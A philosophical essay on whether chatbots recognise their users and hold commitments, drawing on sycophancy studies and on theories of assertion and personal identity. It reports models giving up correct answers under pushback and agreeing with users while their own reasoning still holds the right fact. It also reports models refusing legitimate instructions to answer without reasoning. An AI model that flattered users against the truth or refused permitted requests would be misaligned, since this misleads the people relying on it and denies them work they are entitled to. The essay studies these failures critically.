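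Whether a language model recognizes its user may not have a yes-or-no answer. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) find weighty considerations both for and against the claim that chatbots can make assertions. They draw on how assertion develops in children to argue for a category of proto-assertion, which they apply to chatbots, preferring this to treating a chatbot's words as somebody else's assertions or as part of a fiction. The philosopher Pete Wolfendale takes a similar position. Belshaw reports in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* that Wolfendale places language models within the language community without making them full participants.

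Sambrotta rejects the comparison between chatbots and young children. He argues that a child has an incomplete grasp of the norms for making claims, whereas a chatbot responds to statistical norms, which are a different kind of norm. This assumes that responding to statistical patterns excludes responding to reasons, which needs more support. A better reason for caution is that we call a toddler's first claims "proto-assertions" partly because we know they usually develop into full assertions, and nobody knows this about chatbots in the same way.

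Recognition plausibly comes in degrees. Brinck and Balkenius suggest that robots capable of more demanding forms of recognition can have more complex interactions with people. But the three criteria aren't successive stages, so two systems can differ on them without either clearly recognizing its users more fully. The lending software enforces due dates but gives borrowers no authority over it, while a chatbot that apologizes for everything acts as if it grants its users authority but doesn't hold them to anything.

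Partial commitment is harder to make sense of. The clerk either is or isn't answerable for saying that the museum opens at ten, though it may matter more or less whether she was right. The recognition account's formula is also all or nothing, so the account seems to have two options for handling partial recognition. It could set a threshold and count anything below that as no recognition, or it could let recognition be complete within a limited area. The second option fits children better, since a girl may be fully answerable to her father about whether she has brushed her teeth long before anyone could hold her to a contract.

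A chatbot's area would probably differ from a child's. It might be answerable for a factual claim for as long as the conversation lasts, because it can defend or withdraw the claim there. It would be less plausible to hold it to "I'll remind you on Thursday" if the product had no way to keep that promise. It might also be able to discuss the meaning of "open" subtly but give up a correct answer as soon as a user objected. We would not expect that combination in a person, so a chatbot's success in one of these tasks tells us less about the others than a child's would.

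## How do language models treat their own claims and their users' claims in tests?

Suppose the teacher who is bringing twenty pupils to the museum has a longer conversation with the museum's chatbot. The chatbot responds in every way the thin reading of recognition requires, and each step includes an explanation of what the reply would show on that reading.

1. The teacher mentions her twenty pupils but asks for thirty lunches, one for each, and the chatbot asks which number is right. It has held her to her first figure.
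2. She says twenty is right, and the chatbot reserves twenty lunches for noon. It has let her withdraw a claim and no longer relies on it.
3. The chatbot tells her that the workshop runs from ten until noon, and she asks, "Are you sure?" It looks at the schedule again and confirms the time. It has treated her as entitled to ask for support, and it has stood by its answer.
4. She pastes in an email from the museum's education officer that moves the workshop to eleven. The chatbot says its answer was wrong and moves the lunches to one o'clock. It has withdrawn the claim along with what depended on it.
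5. She complains that it offered her a free guide, and it replies that it said only that guides were available. It has turned down an unfair complaint.
6. She tells it to waive the guide's fee because she is a teacher. It replies that it can't, and tells her whom to ask. It has refused a demand that she has no authority to make.

A test needs to show whether a system responds differently to fair and unfair challenges, and a single reply would not show much. A chatbot that never changed its answers would stand by the ten o'clock start and refuse the free guide, but it would also ignore the email. One that conceded everything would accept the email and give away the guide.

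### Standing by a correct answer

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to side with its user at the expense of the truth. In 2023, Laban and colleagues found that asking only "Are you sure?" made models change an average of 46% of their answers across ten models and seven classification tasks, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026).

That figure can mislead, because a model may change its answer the second time even if nobody objects. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, controlled for this with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They replayed a question and answer with and without one line of pushback, and compared how often the answer changed. They first used 240 short moral stories, which the model had to judge wrong or acceptable.

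How often the models changed their verdicts depended heavily on what the user said. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than without pushback. When the user mildly disputed the verdict without offering another, the increase was only 4.7 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a larger increase after the mild dispute (21.7 points) than after the opposite opinion (13.1 points), while Claude Opus 5 kept its verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5 said in all 21 trial answers that pouring water on an open wound to clean it was acceptable, then answered "wrong" after one line of contrary opinion from the user.

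A changed verdict isn't always a mistake, because an opinion can be evidence and moral stories like these may have no settled answer. But the user offered no argument, and a clerk who reversed herself whenever a caller disagreed would not be committed to her answers.

Longer conversations are harder for models. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a second model play a user who never gives up a false belief and makes a new argument for it every turn. Each conversation ended after 25 turns, or earlier if the tested model asserted the false belief in its own voice and without qualification. The test used 100 questions that assumed a falsehood and 100 that assumed a stereotype.

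| Model | No correction in first reply (falsehoods) | Collapsed within 5 turns (falsehoods) | Collapsed within 25 turns (falsehoods) | Collapsed within 25 turns (stereotypes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% | 62% |

The collapse rates for falsehoods include the few cases where the first reply contained no correction. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, and its judgments matched a human annotator's on 88% of 100 sampled turns.

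An earlier test of this kind, *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), reported that larger models and models trained to reason gave in less. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that its fixed scripts made models seem more resistant than they are. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on 20% of the false presuppositions within five turns when tested with those scripts, compared with 50% when tested with the adaptive user.

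Models weakened their position on 44.3% of the turns in which the simulated user appealed to emotion, compared with 21.6% of those with plain disagreement. This is a correlation, because the simulated user chose its own tactics, but one would not expect this pattern if models changed their positions based on the reasons they were given.

Many models gave in to users while their written reasoning still contained the right answer. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro disagreed for several turns and then agreed, although it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and had planned a correction that never appeared in the reply. Tang and colleagues analyzed cases where models gave in to false presuppositions, and found the correct fact still present in the reasoning in 83% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's cases and 50% of Claude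 Sonnet 5's. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that this mismatch between reasoning and reply is the most common failure in models that reason well.

A model's written reasoning may not accurately record how it reached its reply. If we take it at face value, though, these concessions resemble those of a clerk who tells an angry caller whatever will get him off the phone. She hasn't accepted that he is right, and she no longer requires him to have a reason. A human clerk might also give in after 25 rounds, but Tang and colleagues did not test people in the same conversations.

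### Withdrawing a false answer

Firmness is only half of what the thin reading requires. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both halves in four small open models by answering each of their multiple-choice answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Let *a* be the share of questions a model first gets right, *k* the share of right answers it then gives up, and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects. The change in accuracy is

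Δ = (1 − a)c − ak,

so the challenge improves accuracy whenever a is less than c/(c + k).

Qwen3-4B corrected far more of its wrong answers when it had room for a longer reply. When it could write at most 96 tokens before its final answer, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and gave up 8.4% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and gave up 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Many earlier tests allowed little or no room for a reply, so they probably missed much of this self-correction.

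The gap between 43.2% and 13.6% may reflect sensitivity to whether a complaint is fair. But models also tend to be less certain of their wrong answers, so a model that just answered afresh would also drop more wrong answers than right ones. A replay without the challenge could rule out that explanation, but Lee does not include one.

Huang and Zhang used a second set of questions on arithmetic, in which the model had to follow two counters through many rounds and say whether one of them passed a threshold. When the user mildly disputed the answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 65.2 percentage points more often than right ones. This comparison balanced questions the model usually got right against questions it usually got wrong, which should cancel out the effect of uncertainty alone. Sonnet 4.6 also recalculated when challenged. It showed its calculations in 15% of replies without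 pushback, but in 70% to 91% under four of the six civil forms of pushback, and most of those recalculations reached the correct answer.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite when the user stated a contrary opinion. It gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, and when it showed no calculation, it changed its answer 98% of the time. Counting only how often the models changed their answers would not reveal this difference, because both did so often.

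When a user challenges a claim without giving a reason to withdraw it, the best response is to recheck the claim, because the user has asked for support. On the thin reading, Sonnet 4.6 treated the challenge as a request for support, while Haiku 4.5 treated the contrary opinion more like an instruction.

### When the user gives a reason

Most of these tests withhold reasons on purpose. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) came closer to the teacher's email by separating what a user does, such as asking again or agreeing, from any answer the user supplies. The tests used short factual questions and small open models. Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 wrong answers that stayed wrong when the question was asked again. Repeated asking fixed two of them and starting a new chat fixed none, but supplying the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording.

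This seems to conflict with Lee's finding that a bare challenge prompts many corrections. The most likely explanation is that Tran's simulated user asked for brief answers, since Lee's models also made far fewer corrections when they had to be brief. The tasks also differ. Working through four options can expose a mistake, but trying again does little to help a model retrieve the name of a painter.

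Tran's models also changed right answers to wrong ones when the user supplied a plausible wrong answer. It made little difference whether the user said "you are wrong" or merely stated the correct answer. The models changed their answers because of the answer the user supplied, not because the user challenged them.

Evidence had a similar effect. A retrieved sentence that contained the correct answer fixed 67% to 76% of persistent errors. Sentences that lacked it fixed at most 12% on the main scoring method, and they could overturn up to 70% of a model's correct answers. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that rebuttals with citations were the most likely to turn right answers into wrong ones. The teacher could probably get many chatbots to accept a genuine email from the education officer, but a fake one might work just as well. A good forgery would fool the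 clerk too, so this is not a serious flaw by itself, but it becomes one when a chatbot accepts a citation whether or not it supports the claim.

Making models more stubborn does not solve this. When Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that it stopped abandoning right answers, it also nearly stopped correcting wrong ones, although Lee did not let the model reason first in that test. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) gives the same warning. In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha (2026) tested seven assistants on correct and incorrect suggestions and found that willingness to update does not by itself make a model accept the correct ones and reject the others.

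### Carrying the withdrawal through

If a chatbot admits that a workshop has moved but leaves lunch scheduled in the middle of it, it has not fully withdrawn its answer. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) compares how often models acknowledged a correction with how often they revised their work. On coding tasks, they acknowledged 93.5% of corrections and revised the work for 86.4%. On writing tasks, they acknowledged 84.0% and revised the work for 94.3%, so they sometimes made the change without mentioning it. Silent revision can still count as acknowledgment, which needs no special words, but saying "You're right" and then repeating the same code cannot.

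Small models do worse when a change affects a chain of reasoning. *DeltaLogic* (2026) tests this by editing one premise of a logic problem and having the model draw the conclusion again. On 30 such problems, Qwen3-1.7B was right about 67% of the time before the edit and 47% afterward, mostly because it kept conclusions that no longer followed. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B declined to draw any conclusion once the premise had changed, which avoided outdated commitments but also gave up those that still held.

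The closest test to Brandom's own theory is a single conversation. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, asked Claude Sonnet in November 2025 whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model opposed a ban and favored regulation, partly because such companions give lonely people "genuine comfort". Muhammad then made two further moves:

- He asked it to reconsider using terms such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model accepted that these were serious concerns but kept its conclusion, on the grounds that governments regulate social media without banning it. Muhammad objects that it never explained why exploitation calls for regulation rather than a ban.
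- He stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions worsen mental health. The model agreed that this would contradict the benefits it had claimed, and that "prohibition becomes more defensible". But it discussed the finding as a hypothesis and never said that its earlier claim was false.

Muhammad concludes that the model "does not cleanly own withdrawals". The model describes how someone should revise a view but doesn't quite revise its own, and its readers infer the rest of the revision.

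Muhammad's second move is a weak test of that conclusion, because he stipulated the studies and did not produce any. If a caller asked the clerk to suppose that the museum was shut on Monday, she could work out what would follow without withdrawing anything she had said. The first move is fairer, but keeping a conclusion while adding a reason for it is ordinary argument, even if the reason is poor. Muhammad considers the objection that people hedge in the same way, and replies that other people can later hold them to what they said. This is a good point about how people treat a speaker, but three prompts cannot test it. He would have had to return to the claim about comfort later in the conversation and see whether the model relied on it again.

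### Apologies

Chatbots apologize readily, and an apology looks like acknowledgment. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes an October 2024 conversation that a user opened by complaining to Microsoft Copilot that an earlier answer had cost them $130. Copilot said it was "really sorry" and wanted to "help make things right", although it could see no record of having given such an answer.

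Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots cannot really apologize. They start from Nick Smith's ideal of a "categorical apology", which, among other things, accepts responsibility, treats the victim as a moral agent and commits the speaker to doing better. They hold that an apology requires the parties to recognize each other's moral agency, and that a chatbot can't do its part because it has no beliefs or intentions and cannot sustain a long-term relationship.

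The thin reading requires none of these, and acknowledging a commitment requires less than apologizing does. The clerk can say "Yes, I told you ten, and I was wrong" without feeling remorse. The most useful part of the argument here is that chatbots apologize whether or not the complaint is justified. This can be tested, and Magnus and colleagues suggest that a better chatbot would refuse to apologize when it had made no mistake.

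In some of their examples, the model responds better than Copilot did. In November 2024, a Llama model told a user that it could not provide links to its sources, partly because of copyright. When the user objected that this made no sense, the model identified the claim and retracted it, saying it "shouldn't have made any claims about copyright infringement or neutrality". By contrast, in Lee's tests OLMo-2 7B opened about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" but gave up only about a fifth of its correct answers, so most of its concessions were just politeness.

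### What models do with users' claims

A chatbot that recognized its user would also hold her to what she says. Models are fairly good at noticing when a question takes something false for granted. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the four commercial models stated the correct position in their first reply to 92% to 98% of such questions. They seem less reliable when the user follows up. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports that after the user sought clarification, all the models tested made more errors on unanswerable questions they had first handled correctly.

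Models also treat a statement differently when it is labeled as a user's. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false step, such as a wrong multiplication, in a model's private reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then repeated the same words in a message marked as coming from the user. On 30 math problems, GPT-4o explicitly rejected the false step 40% of the time when it appeared only in its own reasoning, and 90% of the time when the user also seemed to have said it. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate rose from about 53% to 93%. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) had already found that models miss errors in their own output that they catch elsewhere.

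Labeling the false step as a calculator's output worked almost as well for both models as labeling it as the user's. People correct the readings of calculators and barometers without thinking that the instrument has vouched for anything, so the labels' effect doesn't show that the models saw the user as someone who makes claims and can be wrong. The labels change whether the model treats a statement as something separate that it can reject.

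Although the models failed to reject their own false steps, they often reached the right final answer by working around the mistake without mentioning it. Nobody had relied on their private reasoning, so the models did not owe anyone a withdrawal. If they silently worked around a mistake in an answer they had given the teacher, she might have two start times and not know which to believe.

Keeping score on a user also means updating the score when she changes her mind. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) looks at conversations in which a user considers a change to a request and then either rejects or accepts it. Across ten models, 59.63% of the new errors after a rejection included the rejected proposal, and 30.97% of those after an acceptance included the requirement that the accepted change had replaced. These are shares of errors, not of all replies. An error of the first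 kind would be giving the teacher an afternoon booking after she had considered moving to the afternoon workshop and decided against it.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes a system that keeps a list of each speaker's commitments and makes separate calls to a language model to decide whether an utterance adds, concedes or retracts a claim. Developers can therefore use a model to help track commitments, though one might credit the surrounding software with the result. The system doesn't show that a model in an ordinary chat tracks commitments without being asked.

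None of these studies tests whether a model notices when a user contradicts herself, as in the example of the teacher's thirty lunches, and asks which claim she stands by. They also do not measure how often a model asks a user for reasons. Tang and colleagues' simulated user supplied a new argument at every turn, so the tested model never had to ask for one. There is therefore much less evidence that models hold users to their commitments than there is about how models treat their own.

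### Demands the user has no authority to make

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of basic facts without offering evidence against them. In one approach, they got a model to agree that it and the user were friends and that friends trust each other, then appealed to that trust to get it to accept that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Some Gemini and DeepSeek models available in October 2025 gave in. The successors they tested in February 2026 often held out longer and rejected some kinds of pressure that had worked before, but still sometimes gave up these facts. The published examples show that this can happen, but not how often it would happen with ordinary users.

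A friend has the authority to ask for a favor or complain that someone broke a promise to her, but not to decide which city is Spain's capital. A model that accepts a user's demand to decide such a fact is granting her authority over the facts rather than the authority to hold it to its word, which is closer to what Hegel's Master wants from his servant.

Some models object to instructions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes 100 tasks with instructions to suppress reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 openly objected but complied on 17 tasks and refused on 8. GPT-5 objected but complied on 5 and refused on 16. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused once, and three other models neither objected nor refused. The cases of objecting but complying show that some models can express disagreement without disobeying, as an employee might. The refusals don't show that the models were right to refuse, since a user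 may well be entitled to ask for an answer without the reasoning.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation in its consumer chat products, as part of its work on the possible welfare of AI systems. The models are meant to use it in extreme cases of persistent abuse, after attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks them to end the chat. Once a conversation ends, the user can't send more messages in it but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message.

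When a model ends a conversation, it takes an entitlement away from the user, much as exclusion from the festival does in Brandom's example. Being able to leave also makes the model's deference a little less like that of the servant, who cannot leave. But the model uses this ability in response to abuse, not broken commitments, and a doorman can throw people out without holding them to anything they said. To hold the teacher to her word, the chatbot would have to do something more modest, such as refusing to reserve ten extra lunches until she explained them.

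### Recognition or trained imitation

Developers can change many of these responses without trying to teach recognition. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares models trained on reactions expressing either a negative or a positive belief about worth. Llama 3.1 changed its answer after pushback 19 to 23 percentage points more often when trained on the negative belief than when trained on the positive one. The difference was about one point for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4.

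Training may also explain why the models in Tang and colleagues' tests resisted stereotypes better than false facts. The researchers suggest that developers train models to refuse to endorse stereotypes, but not to defend a correct fact against a persistent user. If so, a model that keeps rejecting a stereotype may be avoiding certain sentences out of habit rather than standing by a claim.

A model can also stick to an answer it never gave. Huang and Zhang inserted a verdict that the model would rarely have given, as if it were the model's earlier answer. Even when nobody objected to that verdict, the model was less likely to give its usual one than if it had answered afresh. A person would protest that they had never said such a thing, but the model had only the transcript to go on, so this is not a simple failure. Still, the result means that consistency with earlier text is weak evidence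 that the model treats a claim as its own.

None of this proves that the responses are mere imitation, because a person's upbringing also shapes when she gives way. On the thin reading, imitation differs from recognition in that it would work for familiar complaints but fail when the wording, topic or length of the conversation changed. If the responses stayed appropriate through such changes, that reading would give no further reason to call them imitation. Someone who thinks recognition also requires self-consciousness or concern for the user could accept every result and still call the responses imitation, so more tests of this kind would not settle the disagreement.

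### What would count against recognition

Behavior can still show that a model does not recognize its user, even on the thin reading. To state the main sign exactly, let W be the share of wrong answers that a challenge makes a model withdraw, and R the share of right answers. Both should exclude answers that the model would have changed without the challenge. The following results, found together across many topics and wordings, would count heavily against recognition:

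- W − R is zero or negative, so fair complaints get no more response than unfair ones.
- The model yields to persistence or emotion more readily than to evidence.
- It admits mistakes but keeps relying on the claims it has withdrawn.
- It lets users contradict themselves without comment, and goes on using claims they have taken back.

One of these results alone might show only that a model was bad at arithmetic or had lost track of a long conversation. People fail in these ways too and still recognize one another. Together, the results would leave little reason to say that the model treated anyone's complaint as a complaint.

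Current models do not fit this pattern neatly. Haiku 4.5 showed the first sign in Huang and Zhang's arithmetic test, at least when the user stated a contrary opinion. Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse, and its result is the best evidence so far that a model can treat a user's challenge as a reason to check its answer. But Huang and Zhang gave it only one line of pushback, on questions whose answers it could recalculate, and the newer Sonnet 5 gave way on 74 of Tang and colleagues' 100 false presuppositions within 25 turns. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Sonnet models recognize their users, on the thin reading, only for short exchanges about answers the models can check.

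## Is conversation with a language model one-sided by its structure?

Fenoglio would deny that a future chatbot had committed itself to anything, even if it passed every test of recognition. The chatbot could stand by its right answers, withdraw its wrong ones and hold its users to what they told it, however long the conversation lasted. On Fenoglio's view, a commitment depends on the speaker's position in a practice, and no test of behavior can show that a machine has such a position.

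### Fenoglio's three conditions

Fenoglio calls conversation with a language model "asymmetric communication". He thinks it is real communication. He follows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom communication is complete once the receiver understands an utterance, whatever went on in the sender. The museum's chatbot can therefore inform a teacher, surprise her and change her plans. But all the scorekeeping is hers, because three conditions hold:

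1. Only the human receiver enforces correctness. When the chatbot says that the workshop starts at ten, the teacher decides whether that is right, using standards from practices to which the chatbot doesn't belong.
2. Only humans are accountable. If she acts on the answer, the consequences fall on her and on the people who deployed the chatbot.
3. The standing of an output depends entirely on human uptake. If she reads the answer and rejects it, it counts as a rejected move in the conversation. If nobody reads it, it has no standing at all.

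Fenoglio regards these conditions as structural, so making a chatbot more capable could not change them. It would only make the chatbot more persuasive and the conditions easier to forget.

Fenoglio's argument begins with Wittgenstein's point that a record of behavior fits many different rules. No fact about an isolated system settles which rule it is following, so no such fact can settle whether it has a commitment. To have one, the system must have a place in a practice where others can challenge it, sanction it and withdraw its entitlements, and where it bears the consequences. Fenoglio calls this criterion positional and accepts that no behavioral evidence could satisfy it. He rules out that the machine could "cross the line from its own side", but leaves open whether future institutions could put an AI system in such a position.

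### Position and behavior

The point about rules also applies to the museum's clerk, since nobody could discover her commitments by studying her in isolation. But the chatbot isn't isolated either. The teacher challenges its answers and stops relying on it when it gets them wrong, so it already meets part of the positional test. Fenoglio could reply that the same is true of a faulty barometer. However, the clerk differs from a barometer in her behavior, namely in how she responds to challenges.

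Behavior may therefore be necessary for a commitment even if it is never sufficient. A signature cannot make a contract without another party, but signatures are still relevant to contracts. Fenoglio's argument supports the claim that greater capability could not by itself give a model commitments, but not the stronger claim that greater capability makes no difference. The weaker claim also follows from the recognition account, on which no one, including the clerk, can create a commitment alone.

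A second difficulty concerns where standing comes from. Fenoglio writes that a position in a normative practice is "a standing conferred within human scorekeeping" rather than a capacity. If so, the claim that models have no standing may mean only that people have so far refused to give them any. For centuries, English common law generally prevented a married woman from making contracts in her own name. A lawyer in 1800 could truthfully have said that she had no standing to contract, but it would not have followed that conversation with her was one-sided by its structure. She made promises, kept them and complained when other people broke theirs, even though the law did not recognize this.

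Conferring standing does not always work, because it also depends on the candidate's abilities. It failed with the enlisted horse because the horse could do nothing with its new position, whereas the wife could have used the right to contract if the law had given it to her.

The claim that models have no standing can therefore rest on something models fail to do, and not only on our refusal to grant them standing. But it then requires evidence about models, which the positional test was supposed to make unnecessary.

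### When the chatbot objects

Fenoglio's first condition is hard to reconcile with the teacher who asks for thirty lunches for twenty pupils. If the chatbot asks which number is right and reserves nothing until she answers, then the teacher has made a claim, and the chatbot receives it and holds her to it.

The teacher gets no lunches if she ignores the chatbot's question, so the enforcement doesn't depend on her taking the question up. This weakens one reply Fenoglio could make, that the question is just another output and has no standing until she takes it up. He would do better to say that the museum is enforcing its own rules through software, as the library does when it lends books. This reply works well if someone at the museum wrote a rule that the number of lunches must match the number of visitors, but less well if nobody foresaw the problem and the chatbot picked it up from what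 the teacher had said earlier. The clerk enforces the museum's rules too, and we don't conclude from that that only her employer assesses what callers say.

One can still doubt that the chatbot really assesses the teacher's claim, but that doubt is about what recognition requires, and the structure of the conversation doesn't settle it.

The other two conditions, dependence on uptake and accountability, are less distinctive of conversation with a model than they look. A person's promise also lacks uptake if the letter containing it gets lost, and on the recognition account she would be committed only if somebody attributed the commitment to her. Dependence on uptake makes communication asymmetric only if what the human says never depends on the model's uptake in return. The museum can answer for the chatbot's mistakes without being the only party that does, just as employers answer for their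 clerks but the clerks still have to explain what they did.

### In the game without playing it

Pete Wolfendale gives models more credit. According to Belshaw, he compares their outputs to rumors, which emerge from a diffuse social process without anyone intending them. People can still interpret a rumor, question it and trace it to wider patterns of talk. He also points out that most of us can talk meaningfully about black holes only because we rely on experts. He thinks models may pick up socially grounded content from human language in a similar way, so they are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it".

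A rumor that the museum is closing for good means something and may be false, but if it is false, one can complain only to the people who spread it. If the chatbot were in the game only in this sense, its sentences would have meaning, but it would have no commitments. Wolfendale is arguing against the view that models produce meaningless text, so he and Fenoglio could agree that current models are committed to nothing. The comparison may be a little unfair to chatbots, however, since a chatbot, unlike a rumor, can produce the museum's schedule when the teacher asks how it knows.

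The two disagree much more about what is possible. In an essay for Aeon, Wolfendale asks whether people could build machines that are persons, which would mean respecting their choices and holding them to account. He takes from Kant the idea that free agents act on reasons that others can assess and challenge, and from Hegel the idea that they build frameworks for holding one another accountable. Current models fall short partly because they don't keep learning, as people do, after their training ends. He worries about delegating decisions to agents that are fallible but not responsible. He hopes people will eventually build agents that can question their own motives, and asks what it would mean for us to be responsible to them as well.

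For Wolfendale, then, whether the conversation is one-sided could depend entirely on whether the machine has the right sort of capability. His standard is demanding because he is describing what it takes to be a person. The girl with the dry toothbrush is answerable for saying that she brushed her teeth, though she has probably never asked herself who she wants to be. A machine might likewise be answerable for what it said about opening hours without having the autonomy Wolfendale has in mind.

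Leighton argues that whether models speak depends on which theory of language one uses. On a theory derived from the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker must intend her audience to recognize her intentions, and models fail this requirement. Other theories require causal contact with the things words refer to, or a function like those evolution gives organs, and their supporters disagree about whether models qualify. But all sides can agree that people use language to coordinate, and that models help by responding to what people say, repairing misunderstandings and accepting corrections. Leighton recommends starting from this common ground and adding requirements only where some purpose calls for them.

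This is a sensible way to handle the word "speak", which people use for many purposes. It doesn't make commitment a matter of choice, because anyone who asks whether the chatbot is committed already has a purpose, to find out whether it has to answer for what it said. Leighton himself says it doesn't. He calls models "norm-sensitive", since they adjust to norms, but not "norm-responsible", since they don't recognize themselves as bound by them. Their sentences can function as claims, but the commitments belong to human beings.

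Leighton says better training won't close this gap, but he limits his argument to current architectures and describes what closing it would take. A system would have to identify its earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as a constraint on what it does later, and resolve conflicts by defending, revising or retracting something. Researchers could look for most of this in a system's behavior, so his view is easier to test than Fenoglio's.

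Part of his evidence that models fail is that a model may accept a correction in one chat and repeat the mistake in the next. But this counts as going back on a correction only if the same party was present in both chats.

### Whose promise was it?

Suppose the chatbot told the teacher yesterday, "I'll hold twenty places on Friday's workshop for you", and today she wants to know whether the promise still stands. That depends on which entity made the promise and whether that entity still exists to keep it.

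| Who made the promise? | Still there if she reopens the chat? | Still there if she starts a new chat? | Still there if she reopens the chat after the museum has changed models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model running in one conversation | Yes, or a near-identical successor | No | No |
| The conversation's thread, whichever model runs it | Yes | No | Yes |
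| The trained character | Yes, if it stays in character | Yes | Only if the new model has the same character |
| An agent with stored memory | Yes | Yes, if it stored the promise | Yes, if the memory carries over |

The weights last longer than a conversation, but they are poorly suited to being the party that makes a promise. The same weights may be used to serve a bank and a thousand other visitors to the museum, and could be used to promise the last twenty places to two schools at once. A company can make the same mistake, but its staff keep records and resolve the conflict. Making a promise also doesn't change the weights, so they contain no record of it. The hardware is no better suited. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that a single conversation can pass through servers in New York, Texas and California, while each server handles many conversations.

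The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, identifies the chatbot we talk to with a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. Jonathan Birch thinks that even this entity is an illusion, because he sees only a transcript and the similarity of the weights connecting one step of the conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more connects the steps, because a model stores intermediate results for every token it reads or writes and uses them in later steps. They calculate that when Llama 3 70B predicts what follows token 101, it draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions.

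Some of these links appear to carry something like an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the line began and steered the line toward ending on that word. A chatbot holding places for the teacher may therefore be guided by more than the words it has already produced.

When the teacher reopens the chat, the software often has to rebuild the model's intermediate results from the transcript. With the same model they come out almost exactly as before, and Beckmann and Butlin allow that the mind in the conversation could then be either the same individual after an interruption or a faithful successor. A different model cannot use the old results and has to compute its own, and in that case Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a second mind has taken over the conversation. Chalmers would say the teacher is still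 talking to the same interlocutor.

Chalmers's view suits commitments better, even if Beckmann and Butlin are right about minds. A museum still owes refunds that a retired director promised, because his successors took over his promises along with his files. A new model could take over an old one's promise in the same way, if it treated the promise as its own rather than just reading it. One drawback is that anyone who can edit the transcript can change what the party supposedly promised. Huang and Zhang found that an answer they had inserted under a model's name could sway the model's later verdict, so the model may not notice the forgery.

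If the teacher starts a new chat, she is talking to a new interlocutor on either view. Nobody has released yesterday's interlocutor from its promise, but she can't reach it from the new chat. This also weakens Leighton's evidence, because a chatbot that repeats a mistake in a new chat may be no more inconsistent than a second clerk who never heard that the first was corrected.

The trained character might seem to solve this problem, since users meet much the same helpful assistant in every chat. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that one can recognize again and interpret as a character. They cite experiments in which Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 kinds of character. In one model, four dimensions explained 70% of how internal activity varied between roles. In all three, the main dimension ran from roles close to the usual assistant, such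 as librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon.

This suggests that the assistant is a real pattern in the model. It gives the teacher some reason to expect that the next chat will also be polite and fairly honest, but it doesn't identify anyone who owes her twenty places. If the character is present in every conversation, it has made as many conflicting promises as the weights have. If it exists only while the chatbot stays in character, a user could end both the character and its promise by talking the chatbot into playing a villain. We hold people to a stricter standard, since a kind man who turns cruel still owes what he borrowed.

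An agent with stored memory is the best candidate. Memory matters because "Every day for the LLM is day 1," as Milco writes in *Deontic Scorekeeping, Commitment Laundering, and the Ring of Gyges*, a blog post he describes as tentative. He compares models to a person with severe memory loss, whose commitments are constantly wiped away. In fact, a person who forgets a promise is still bound by it, but somebody has to remind him before he can keep it. If the museum's system stores a note of the twenty places and checks it before selling any more, the teacher doesn't need to remind it.

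But storing the note is not enough. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can pass tests of recall and still fail to act according to its identity. It might state its role, constraints and goals at different points in a conversation without all of them ever being active together. The booking agent could recite its promise whenever the teacher asked and still sell her places to the next visitor.

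Leighton similarly says that "retrieval is not ownership". But if the note governed what the agent sold, and the agent put things right when two promises clashed, it would be hard to say what else ownership requires, apart from the self-consciousness that Leighton builds into it.

A model's view of itself also matters, because acknowledging a promise means accepting it as one's own. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models to use "I" for different things, including their weights, a single instance and their whole model family. A model that identified with a single conversation could sincerely disown a promise made in an earlier one, while a model that identified with its family would have reason to accept a promise by its predecessor. If developers can choose between these identities, a model's view of itself can't alone determine who is bound, just as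 a debtor can't escape a debt by announcing that he is a new man. The teacher also needs a way to tell which party she is dealing with.

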